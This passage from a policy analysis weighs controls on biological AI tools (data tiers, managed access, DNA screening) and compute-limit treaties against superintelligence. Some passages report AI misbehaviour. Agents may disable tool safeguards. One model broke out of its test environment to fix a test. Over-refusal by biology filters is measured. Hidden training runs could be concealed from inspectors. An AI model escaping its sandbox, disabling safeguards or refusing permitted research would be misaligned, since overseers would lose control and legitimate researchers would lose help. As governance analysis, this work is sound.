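| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority | None, or optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Genomes, proteins and structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access |
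| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals infect new hosts, survive outside them or escape detection | Accredited identity |
| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of the intended use |
| BDL-4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that spread or harm more than the natural ones | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, researchers would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and could take the results away only after a check. OpenSAFELY already lets researchers study English health records this way. Training a large AI model inside such an environment would take much more computing power, and the existing examples don't show that it would work.

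The scheme covers only newly created data. Bloomfield and colleagues want to control the most worrying datasets before they are generally available to AI developers. Leaving older data open makes sense, because thousands of people may already have copies of a public virus archive. Closing the archive would not remove those copies, but it would slow down honest researchers who need it later.

New data could still matter a great deal, because most of the measurements of virus behaviour that design models lack have not been made yet. Making them is expensive and requires expert laboratories, so there are few producers to supervise.

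The burden would fall on a small group, mostly virologists and vaccine developers, and would depend on how long they wait for permission. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that decide who may see human genetic data can take months. Suppose 200 projects a year need restricted virus data, each employs two people who cost $100,000 a year, and they can do nothing useful while they wait. A three-month wait costs

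200 × 2 × $25,000 = $10 million a year

With a two-week limit, the cost falls to about $1.5 million. Bloomfield and colleagues ask for a guaranteed deadline and a right of appeal. They would also lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, when delay does the most damage. An independent board would write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as government grantees.

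The scheme assumes that a model needs measurements of behaviour to acquire dangerous abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues admit this may be wrong, since several models already predict how well a virus will thrive from genetic sequences alone. If future models can learn the other dangerous abilities from sequences too, the data they need is already public and the controls will remove very little danger.

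Rivera argues that rich laboratories can get round a data restriction by producing their own data, while poorer ones have to go without. He accepts access controls for a few high-risk datasets, provided the government supplies the computers to work on them.

Another US rule already limits the supply of such data. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, a July 2026 policy bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which includes experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment. Some projects may still qualify for funding after a special review. The policy restricts experiments rather than data, but it also lowers the risk of misuse by preventing some data from being created. That reduction in risk should not count as a benefit of the data levels.

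### Managed access to models

Managed access lets the developer keep a dangerous ability in the model and choose who can use it. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose a system for NTI with four levels of risk. The checks depend on the risk level and on whether a user downloads the whole model or only sends requests to the developer's computers.

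| Risk level | Example of a model | Who may download it | Who may use it remotely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Covers many kinds of protein or DNA, without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | The same, with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
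| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens' genomes and validated with new laboratory data | The same, with a specific project that needs it | The same, with a reason to use it |

An institutional email address might be enough to establish that a user is legitimate. To confirm that the user has a reason to use the tool, the developer might hold a video call, look at an identity document and check the person's publications. To verify a specific project, the developer would ask for grant documents or contact a colleague of the applicant. A structure predictor such as AlphaFold 2 closely resembles the example at level 1, which has no checks.

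Remote access has looser checks because the developer can watch for unusual requests and cut a user off. It also helps biologists who lack the computers or skill to run a model themselves. Google DeepMind already does something similar with AlphaFold 3, which anyone can use online but only non-commercial users can download.

The checks would stop an outsider with no scientific connections more reliably than a graduate student at a respected university. This limits how much harm the checks can prevent, because outsiders are the people most likely to get stuck in the laboratory anyway, and a state programme can supply its staff with genuine institutional addresses. The checks also tend to reject honest people at new or poor institutions, especially in the Global South, so Carter and Butchello want flexible criteria. One of their interviewees pointed out that some scientists may fear identifying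 themselves because their research could make them a target for funding cuts or intimidation.

### The EBRC's objection, and the replies

In EBRC's September 2025 white paper, published four months before NTI's framework, Rivera concluded that managed access was not the right control for the biological models of the time. His main objection was the cost to university groups, which build many of these models. To offer remote access, a group has to rent servers, write the software and maintain it for years, usually without the money or staff to do so. It would also have to decide which users to trust, and biologists aren't trained to do that.

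Withholding a model's weights would hurt users too, because many researchers adapt a model to their own problem by training it further, which generally requires the weights. When *Nature* published AlphaFold 3 without its code, a group of scientists complained that even the peer reviewers had been unable to test it properly. Restrictions can also lead to duplicated work. Before AlphaFold 3, researchers had spent time building OpenFold, an open copy of AlphaFold 2.

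*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia academic, suggests that scientists who release a model under managed access may get no credit for it when they seek promotion. The author sits on promotion committees and says it took years to persuade them to value open-source software.

Carter and Butchello accept that small groups can't afford this alone. They want funders to pay for hosting, and shared platforms to do the checking for many developers. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research, has already committed to such a platform for its own tools.

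The cost also depends on how many models need protection. If hosting and checking cost $200,000 a year for each model, covering all 1,131 tools that the RAND Europe team found would cost about $226 million a year. Covering only the 13 that it rated of highest concern would cost $2.6 million a year, which a funder could easily pay.

Rivera's recommendations come close to this. He wants the US Department of Energy's national laboratories to host high-risk models under tiered access if such models appear, which he expects in the near to medium term. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether any current model is dangerous enough to justify restricting it. Rivera says nobody has defined the threats clearly enough to tell, and he wants the government to define them first. His objection is strong against a rule covering all biological models, but much weaker against a rule that covers a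 short list of them and comes with funding.

### Harmless questions that models refuse

The best measurements of how much safeguards hinder legitimate users come from tests of general-purpose models, which refuse some biology questions. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of 52 models with 542 questions written by experts. Models should always refuse 249 of them. Another 149 concern research with both good and harmful uses, which a model should discuss only with verified researchers. The other 144 are harmless, though some are close to dangerous topics.

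Almost every model answered almost all of the 144 harmless questions, and many answered all of them. The lowest-scoring model answered 75% and refused about 36. Refusal rates on the questions that models should refuse varied far more, from under 10% to almost 100%.

The most cautious models refused more of the harmless questions, but mainly those close to the boundary between harmless and dangerous. Better safeguards can avoid these extra refusals. When Google tightened the safeguards on Gemini 3.1 Pro, its refusals of dangerous questions rose by almost 30% and its answers to harmless ones did not change.

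These results understate how much refusals hinder specialists. BioTIER counts a refusal of any of the 149 dual-use questions as correct, even though a virologist without verified access may need the answer for her work. The test also counts questions rather than measuring how much research a refusal delays. One refusal in the middle of a drug project may do more harm than 50 refused homework questions.

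Claude Fable 5 shows how much a restriction can hinder researchers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) confirms that the company launched the model in June with almost all biology questions blocked. The system passed these questions to a less capable model instead of refusing outright, so BioTIER might have counted the result as an answer even though the user got worse help.

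On 7 August Anthropic released a more precise filter, which it says cut these switches by about 85%. Anthropic reports that the new filter still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests. If so, most of the first filter's blocking inconvenienced users without adding much safety. Anthropic defends the broad filter by saying that perfecting it first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

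The 85% is a share of questions, so the lost value may have fallen by much less. The filter still diverts requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic says Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". The company gives life scientists looser safeguards on some of its other models through a verification programme, which is a form of managed access.

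### Leakage

Leakage happens when people get round a restriction by using something it does not cover. The most obvious route is to use models that are already public, which include most of the tools the RAND Europe team rated as the highest concern.

Developers abroad also limit how much danger a restriction removes. Bloomfield and colleagues say their data levels will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules, because open data crosses borders instantly. Open models do too, so restrictions on them also depend on other countries adopting similar rules.

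The third route is a general-purpose model that works as an agent, choosing and running other programs by itself. The Frontier Model Forum warns in its July 2026 brief that such agents may find substitutes for a restricted tool or reproduce part of what it does. They can also combine several tools that each look acceptable alone. The Forum cites experiments suggesting that safeguards built into individual biological tools won't be enough, because an agent may ignore or disable them. It therefore recommends controls on the agents too, such as logging, extra authorisation and human review of risky work.

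Leakage can make a restriction much less effective than a test of its checks would suggest. Suppose 100 would-be attackers want help from a design model, and a country puts its new models under managed access. Sixty can do just as well with a model that is already public, 15 with a foreign one and 10 with an agent that combines permitted tools. Only the remaining 15 need a restricted model. If the checks turn away two-thirds of them, the rule stops 10 of the 100 attackers from getting help.

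Leakage is smaller when the new models are much better than the public ones, because attackers who switch to an old model get less help. That advantage may not last. SecureBio found that even the most cautious open-weight model refused less than half of the questions it should have refused, and estimates that closed models lead open ones by only about four months. If that lead is similar in dangerous biology, refusals by the best closed models delay access to the same help by months.

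### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Screening applies to orders for DNA and RNA, whatever model produced the design. Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, describes how suppliers, including his own company, check their orders. Software compares each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the purpose before deciding whether to fill the order.

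Most customers of DNA suppliers order nothing that resembles a pathogen, so screening should affect them little. Those who work on pathogens face delays and paperwork. Carter and Butchello note that suppliers often ask these customers for signed approval from a biosafety officer, which is stricter than anything in NTI's scheme for AI models. Suppliers pay for the checks and sometimes turn away business. Even so, American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter in June 2026 asking for compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Their reasons are commercial as well as public-spirited, because rivals can currently save money by skipping the checks.

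The share of misuse that screening stops depends on how many companies take part and how well their software works. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out the targets of Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity projects that also paid for NTI's framework. By 2030 it wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose exactly 80% screen and nine in ten of those would recognise a given dangerous order. An attacker who picks one supplier at random then fails 72% of the time:

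0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

The 72% chance that an attacker fails drops if he can tell which suppliers don't screen, so Sentinel Bio also wants to keep that information hard to find. It also drops if he can try another supplier after a refusal. With two independent tries, he would fail only 52% of the time (0.72 × 0.72), unless the first supplier reports him and the police act in time.

AI may make screening software less effective. A model can propose a sequence that works like a known toxin but looks different, so software that compares it with known sequences may miss it. The Frontier Model Forum cites tests in which upgraded software caught some of these altered sequences, and says developers will have to keep updating it.

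Screening has no effect on poisons that a chemist can make without DNA, or on a pathogen that an attacker already has. Rivera also points out that screening is one of the last checks before someone builds a hazard, so if it fails, there may be little else to stop an attacker. He supports it as one safeguard among several.

### What the law requires

Screening began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists showed that they could make poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Software for checking orders followed in the mid-2000s. In 2024 the US government required researchers to buy from suppliers that screen as a condition of federal funding, but it relied largely on the suppliers' own statements that they did so.

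The US policy of 5 November 2026 replaces that system and takes full effect in October 2027. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, approved suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of DNA and RNA, and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems itself. The policy also covers benchtop machines that make DNA in a laboratory. These machines will normally have to block any job that an approved screening system has not authorised. People who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

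The policy still leaves out privately funded buyers. A Senate bill, S. 3741, would cover them. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) says the bill would have the Commerce Department require gene synthesis companies to screen their orders and customers. The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197, and in mid-November 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative was still urging Congress to merge the two and pass the result. California has been considering a similar state bill.

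In its October 2024 guidance, the UK government asks suppliers to screen but does not compel them. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed compulsory screening as part of a Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and the member states must agree to before it becomes law. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to follow them.

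### Which instrument removes the most harm for the research it costs

| Rank | Instrument | Main reason for its place | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Screening of all DNA orders | Applies to designs from any model; most customers hardly notice | Fairly firm |
| 2 | Controls on new data at BDL-3 and BDL-4 | Affects few researchers, and attackers have no copies yet | Weak |
| 3 | Managed access to new high-risk models, with funded hosting | Lets virologists keep the tool, but attackers have other models | Weak |
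| 4 | Leaving virus data out of openly released models | Takes the ability away from virologists, perhaps not for good from attackers | Weak |

The case for putting screening first doesn't depend on exact numbers. Leakage to public or foreign models barely affects screening, and even people who oppose restrictions on the models support it. It would no longer come first if AI-designed sequences routinely got past the screening software, or if many suppliers stayed outside the rules.

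The order of the other three could easily change. Second place depends on whether future models need measurements of virus behaviour, which researchers could test by training the same model with and without them. Exclusion would rank above managed access for a developer determined to publish the weights, because publishing them rules out managed access, while exclusion at least makes misuse harder.

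The value of each measure also depends on the others. In the leakage example, managed access stopped 10 attackers out of 100. If DNA screening already stops 72 of the 100, only 28 remain, and managed access that stops a tenth of them removes about three more. The burden on researchers is the same in both cases, so the burden per attacker stopped is more than three times as large with screening in place. The case for restricting the models is therefore stronger while privately funded buyers can still order unscreened DNA.

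## Specialised systems under compute limits and bans on superintelligence

Some of the strictest proposals for AI aim to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. Their supporters fear that it could escape human control and kill everyone. These proposals are not aimed at specialised systems such as AlphaFold 2, but they can still stop work on proteins or mathematical proofs. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the proposals limit things that inspectors can check, such as training compute, chips and research methods, which specialised systems also depend on.

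### The MIRI draft treaty

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They accept that governments are not yet willing to sign such a treaty.

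The draft sorts new training runs by compute:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, a developer needs no permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must report the run in advance and show the coalition's staff all the code and data. Inspectors from the United States and China must be at the site and approve the run in writing, and either can refuse. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list.
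- Above 10^24 FLOP, the treaty bans the run.

A separate limit bans further training of an existing model beyond 10^23 FLOP.

The ban applies to training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is a low limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and because better methods keep making models more capable for the same amount of compute.

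The lower threshold may matter more for university laboratories. Sixteen Nvidia H100s, which are standard AI chips, reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, that run costs about $7,000, less than many laboratory instruments. According to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, both academic and company laboratories have trained biological models at this scale or above. Under the draft, a biology department would need inspectors from two governments to approve a run of this size.

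The draft would also require anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep the chips in a declared facility open to inspection. This rule would cover a trading firm with a modest cluster, even if the firm never trained a large model. The draft would also restrict research on better ways of training general-purpose AI, methods for training across computers in different locations, and the design of faster or more efficient AI chips.

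### The wording of the exceptions

Article IV of the draft lets the coalition's Technical Body "authorize specific carveouts" from the compute limits for activities such as safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Carveouts can also cover "other activities deemed safe by the Director-General", who heads that body. They "may allow for training runs larger than the Strict Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP, under the Technical Body's oversight. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they may create "a presumption of approval".

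Article VIII exempts research on specific applications from restrictions if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities toward ASI levels", where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Its examples are "medical diagnosis, scientific discovery, or industrial automation". The next paragraph of the article describes application-specific research as "permitted and encouraged" and adds drug discovery and materials science to the examples.

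That second paragraph is stricter, because it requires that the research "does not advance general cognitive capabilities" at all. If a team working on proteins found a training method that also made language models slightly better, it might satisfy the first version, since a slight improvement is far from superintelligence, but it would fail the second.

The research exception applies automatically to any project that meets its condition, though the Technical Body interprets where the boundary lies. The compute exception is discretionary. The Director-General decides which activities are safe, and the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, appoints the Director-General and can dismiss them. Either country can veto an exception, so a British company that wanted to train a large protein model would need an exception that neither country vetoed.

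The Director-General can also tighten the compute thresholds or the boundaries of restricted research immediately, for 30 days, if waiting would pose a security risk. Neither list of examples includes finance, although both are open-ended.

### An American order that was stricter on biology

MIRI's draft is more lenient towards systems with a narrow purpose, whereas a US executive order of October 2023 applied more scrutiny to biological models. The order required developers to tell the government about their security and safety testing for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but for models using "primarily biological sequence data" the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Developers did not need permission to train either kind of model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

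The two rules differ because they are meant to prevent different things. The order addressed misuse, and a model that designs biological sequences might help someone cause an epidemic even if it can do nothing else. The treaty addresses loss of control, which seems unlikely with a model that only handles DNA. A government worried about both could reasonably exempt genome models from a rule against loss of control and single them out in a rule against misuse.

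The research exemption in the EU's AI Act depends on purpose alone. Article 2 exempts AI systems and models that developers build and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research and testing on any model before it reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A university's protein model is therefore exempt, but a similar model that a company sells to hospitals for diagnosing patients is not.

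That research exemption suits a law about products, but it would defeat the purpose of a ban on superintelligence, because the research itself is the dangerous step. A company could train the world's most powerful model, never sell it, and call the project research. The MIRI draft therefore has no general exemption for science and restricts research based on what it might advance.

### Where specialised systems fall

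Published figures are enough to place most of the best-known systems.

AlphaFold 2's developers reported training it on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips for about 11 days. Each core can do at most about 61.5 trillion operations a second, which gives an upper limit for that run:

128 × 61.5 trillion × 950,000 seconds = about 7.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The developers of ESM3, the protein model, reported 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for its largest version. For Evo 2, the DNA model, a common rule of thumb gives an estimate: multiply six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and by the number of units of data it reads in training. The largest version has 40 billion parameters and read 9.3 trillion letters of DNA:

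6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion = about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

The total training compute of the larger version of Goedel-Prover-V2 is harder to estimate. Its developers started from Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model trained on about 36 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and trained it further on proofs. The same rule gives about 7 × 10^24 FLOP for Qwen3-32B, but there seems to be no published total for the further training.

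| System | Training compute (FLOP) | MIRI draft, with no exception | US order of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | At most 7.5 × 10^21 | No permission needed | No report |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model | 6 × 10^23 | Approval and monitoring | Above the threshold |
| ESM3, largest version | 1.07 × 10^24 | Banned | Above the threshold |
| Evo 2, largest version | About 2.2 × 10^24 | Banned | Above the threshold |
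| Goedel-Prover-V2, larger version | Unknown for the proof training; about 7 × 10^24 for the original model | Depends on the unknown figure | No report |

The table shows how the rules would treat a new run of the same size. The MIRI draft would let people keep using existing models. It would treat new proof training on an existing model as further training, so a team could repeat that stage without permission if it stayed below 10^22 FLOP. By the rule of thumb, that limit is about 52 billion tokens for a model of this size. The treaty would ban the run only above about 520 billion tokens.

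ESM3 used 7% more training compute than MIRI's limit allows, while AlphaFold 2, probably the most useful of these systems so far, is well below the level at which developers would need permission. A compute limit would therefore allow some of the most valuable specialised systems without an exemption. But that may not last, because Epoch AI found that the compute used to train biological sequence models had grown eight- to tenfold a year over six years. At ninefold growth, a line of models that starts at 10^22 FLOP passes 10^24 in just over two years.

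The US order also left a gap for general-purpose models trained on biological data. Epoch AI estimates that the main public databases hold about 7 billion protein sequences. If each has 200 amino acids, that is 1.4 trillion units of data. A general-purpose model trained with 10^25 FLOP typically uses about 10 trillion, so a developer could have included all of those sequences without making the model "primarily" biological, and would not have had to report it. xTrimoPGLM-100B, which Epoch AI identified as over the threshold, came from researchers in China, where the US would have struggled to enforce a reporting duty.

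### The argument for exempting specialised systems

The case for an exemption combines three claims:

1. Specialised systems lack the general competence and autonomy that would make superintelligence dangerous.
2. They supply much of the benefit that people want from AI.
3. Inspectors can tell them apart from the systems that a ban is meant to stop.

If all three are true, an exemption saves a lot of value and adds little risk.

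*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) develops this case most fully. Aguirre, a physicist, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. He sees the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and DeepMind's AlphaGo is highly capable but only plays Go. Aguirre calls systems that lack at least one of the three properties "Tool AI" and wants companies to build many more of them.

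Aguirre's proposed rules follow the same division. Developers of systems with all three properties would be liable for harm even if nobody could prove they were careless. A developer who showed that a system was narrow, weak or passive would face only ordinary liability. Aguirre also wants to cap training compute at 10^27 FLOP and limit how fast a model may run. The training cap is a thousand times the threshold in MIRI's ban and about 450 times the compute used to train Evo 2, so all the systems in the table fall far below it.

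Aguirre thinks that without superintelligence "we may lose surprisingly little". He argues that people have only begun to use existing systems, that some of the most capable ones, such as those for scientific prediction, are already narrow, and that medical researchers need better tools more than they need machines to replace them. If superintelligence turns out to offer something that tools can't, people can still build it once they know how to do so safely.

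He admits that cures would take longer and that this is a real drawback. Patients who die in the meantime would never benefit from them. The size of this loss depends on how much sooner superintelligence would have found the cures, which nobody knows.

### Tools under pressure to become agents

The best-known objection to relying on tools comes from the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The essay responds to Holden Karnofsky, who had used Google Maps to explain that a tool works out the best route and displays it, while an agent works it out and drives there.

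Gwern's economic argument is that people slow machines down. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time a trading program takes to act, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. A firm that removes the supervisor can beat one that doesn't. In chess contests where people and programs played as teams, people at first improved the programs' play, but by around 2007 human mistakes were increasingly losing games.

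By the same arithmetic, though, taking people out of the process would save little time in much of biology. If a structure prediction takes ten minutes, a biologist spends a day deciding what to do with it, and the resulting experiment takes 30 days, removing the biologist shortens the work by about 3%. If laboratory robots cut the experiment to a day, her decision would take up half the time, and the pressure to remove her would grow.

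Gwern also argues that agents become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. A protein model that selects the next protein to measure might need far fewer measurements than one that receives a fixed dataset. An agent can behave like a tool by only answering questions, so in principle it should never do worse than a tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

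Both arguments give good reasons to expect more autonomy, but they do not show that a narrow system will become general. Trading programs have acted without human approval for years and can still only trade. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, makes the related argument that AI systems behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. Its main examples involve general-purpose language models, such as an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

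More damagingly, Aguirre himself concedes that pushing hard on any one of his three properties tends to increase the others. Driving seems like a narrow task, but a car needs broad knowledge of the world to handle rare situations safely. MIRI's draft lists self-driving vehicles among its exceptions, so it may exempt one of the specialised systems most likely to need general competence.

The claim that specialised systems lack general competence is therefore strong for AlphaFold 2 and Evo 2, which work only with molecules. It is weaker for self-driving cars, and weaker still for provers that start out as general-purpose language models. Narrow systems can also be misused, and Aguirre would put an expert virology system under stricter rules even if it were narrow and passive.

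### Methods and chips that carry over

A specialised project can help to build general AI without producing a dangerous system. For example, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's leading language models, in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of normal progress. An official who reviewed the project beforehand might well have classed it as application-specific.

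In biology, most of the known borrowing has been from general AI to specialised systems. Epoch AI describes how developers applied language model designs to proteins and DNA. In mathematics, the best-documented advance also came from a general method that improved proofs. This suggests that spillover from specialised work to general AI is uncommon, but that would not much reassure someone who thinks a single superintelligence could end humanity.

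To contain such discoveries, the draft calls for each country to set up a secure channel for researchers to report any they make by accident. Researchers also could not publish any method that counted as banned research. A biologist who found a much better way to train protein models might have to hand it over and stop using it, even though she had broken no rule.

Progress in methods also affects where the limits need to be. According to Scher and colleagues, the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued despite the research restrictions, the coalition would have to lower its ban to keep the same models out of reach:

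10^24 ÷ (3 × 3 × 3 × 3) = about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP after four years

At that level the ban would cover more than a dozen older biological models as well as ESM3 and Evo 2. Even if few developers need an exception in the first year, it could be essential by the fifth.

The treaty's limits on chip design cause a different problem, because exempting an application cannot restore progress in hardware. Aguirre cites a finding that the cost of a given amount of computing performance has fallen by about 30% a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 million today would cost about $28,000 in ten years. If the limits stopped this decline, the run would still cost $1 million for everyone, including a protein laboratory.

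### Benefits that depend on general models

Aguirre's claim about benefits is easiest to defend for protein structure prediction. AlphaFold 2 did this with little compute, and general-purpose chat models still do it badly. A ban on larger general-purpose models would hardly affect that benefit.

The claim is much weaker in mathematics, where general-purpose models with access to a proof checker have overtaken a leading specialised prover on open problems. Exempting specialised provers while freezing general-purpose models would protect the weaker tool. The freeze would also hold back specialised provers, because many of them start from a general-purpose model and improve when their developers switch to a better one. Under MIRI's draft, developers would have to keep using models that predate the treaty or smaller new ones.

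Under the draft, companies could go on running existing models and do limited further training, so mathematicians would keep the tools they have but miss out on later improvements. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that stopping at models of GPT-4's generation would still leave enough for 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth". Webb was guessing how long people would take to find uses for a fixed technology, and later models have solved problems that GPT-4 could not.

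In finance, the exemption would make little difference to the fastest trading programs, which don't need a large training run. Fraud detection and credit scoring can often use small models too. But a bank that relies on a large language model to read documents would be in the same position as the mathematicians.

No good estimate exists of how much of AI's total benefit comes from specialised systems. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities", but do not put a value on the loss. The evidence from protein science and mathematical proofs points in opposite directions, so the claim that specialised systems provide "much of the benefit" is probably true of some sciences but not in general.

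### Hiding a banned project inside an exempt one

An exemption gives anyone who wants to build a banned system a reason to make it look exempt. How easily they could do so depends on the exemption's wording.

Suppose a treaty exempted models trained on "primarily" biological data, the word used in the American order. A developer could get permission for a training run of 10^25 FLOP and use 51% of it on DNA and 49% on ordinary text. The text would then account for 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, almost five times the level at which MIRI's ban begins. A rule that allowed no general text would close this loophole, and inspectors could enforce it by looking at the data, since DNA and protein sequences look nothing like English.

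A developer could also show inspectors an honest project and use the chips for something else at night. A cluster that takes 100 days to complete the exempt run of 10^25 FLOP could complete a run at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in ten days. Checking the data before training begins would not reveal the hidden run. The draft therefore provides for inspectors, cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work to confirm what the chips are doing. If the coalition can't confirm this, the draft allows it to have the chips switched off.

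Research is harder to police, because a few people with ordinary computers can work on a new method. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. The draft suggests interviewing researchers in neighbouring fields, monitoring where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. Article IX of the version on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also provides for monitoring the researchers' whereabouts.

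The auditors would go to high-risk organisations, including those with "projects difficult to distinguish from Restricted Research". A laboratory that trains large protein models with language-model methods closely fits that description. The exemption would let its scientists continue, but they might have to work with a foreign auditor on site and answer questions about their former colleagues.

Inspectors with full access to a system's data and chips could therefore probably tell a pure biology model from a general-purpose one. They would have much more trouble with a theorem prover or a self-driving system, which may legitimately need text or broad knowledge. How reliably inspectors can identify exempt systems depends on the quality of the inspections, which are part of the cost of the restrictions.

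### Yudkowsky's exception for biology

Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, proposed a much narrower exception two years before the draft. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), first published in *Time*, called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. If he could write the law freely, he might allow one exception, for AI trained "solely to solve problems in biology and biotechnology", as long as developers did not train it on text from the internet or to the point where it started "talking or planning".

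These conditions are easier to check than MIRI's. An inspector can look for internet text in a dataset, whereas deciding whether a project advances "general cognitive capabilities" takes judgement. AlphaFold 2 and Evo 2 would qualify. Goedel-Prover-V2 would not, because it has nothing to do with biology and the model it was built on learned from internet text. Trading systems would not qualify either.

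The exception also covers the specialised systems that worry biosecurity researchers most. A model trained only on virus genomes could satisfy all of Yudkowsky's conditions. He was writing about human extinction through loss of control, so his exception does not justify relaxing the restrictions on data and access that people propose for other reasons.

Yudkowsky would give up the exception immediately if it complicated the agreement even slightly. This follows from his estimate of the danger, since someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone will accept the loss of every future protein model to make a ban a little more likely to work. The case for giving up the exception is much weaker for someone who thinks the danger is small, or who thinks an exemption would make countries more willing to sign. Scher and colleagues seem to see some value in the second point, since MIRI's later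 draft has wider exceptions and they describe it as a balance between political viability and effectiveness.

### People who reject the ban itself

The dispute over exemptions assumes that some ban is worth having, which many people deny. A ban does have substantial support. Scher and colleagues note in the 2026 conference version of their paper that tens of thousands of people signed a call in late 2025 to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. But in a 2023 survey of AI researchers that they also cite, 62% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, below 10% if AI comes to outperform people at every task, while 38% put it at 10% or more. They reply that even a 10% chance would be intolerable in any other industry.

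Some critics would rather prepare for dangerous AI than prevent it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues for speeding up defensive technology. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue for making society more resilient and warn that trying to stop AI from spreading would concentrate power and be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues answer that some attacks, possibly including biological ones, may cost too little to mount and be too hard to defend against, and that defences may arrive after the first attack.

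Another objection is that the treaty would give governments dangerous powers. They would know where almost all large groups of AI chips are, what people run on them and which researchers to watch. Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could abuse this, but they consider it a smaller danger than letting a handful of people at one company control a superintelligence. Readers will accept that comparison only if they think a company might soon build one.

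For these critics, an exemption for specialised systems would make a bad treaty somewhat less harmful. A protein laboratory with permission to train models would still need approved chips, and its government would still hold the new powers. A broad and reliable exemption could satisfy someone who objects mainly to lost medical research, but not someone who objects to the surveillance, because the exemption would require inspectors to look inside more laboratories.

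## Comparing the cost of a restriction with its benefit

A restriction is worth having if the harm it prevents in an average year exceeds the value it destroys plus the cost of enforcing it. When the harm is a rare catastrophe, the test is

p × e × L > V × (1 − s) + C

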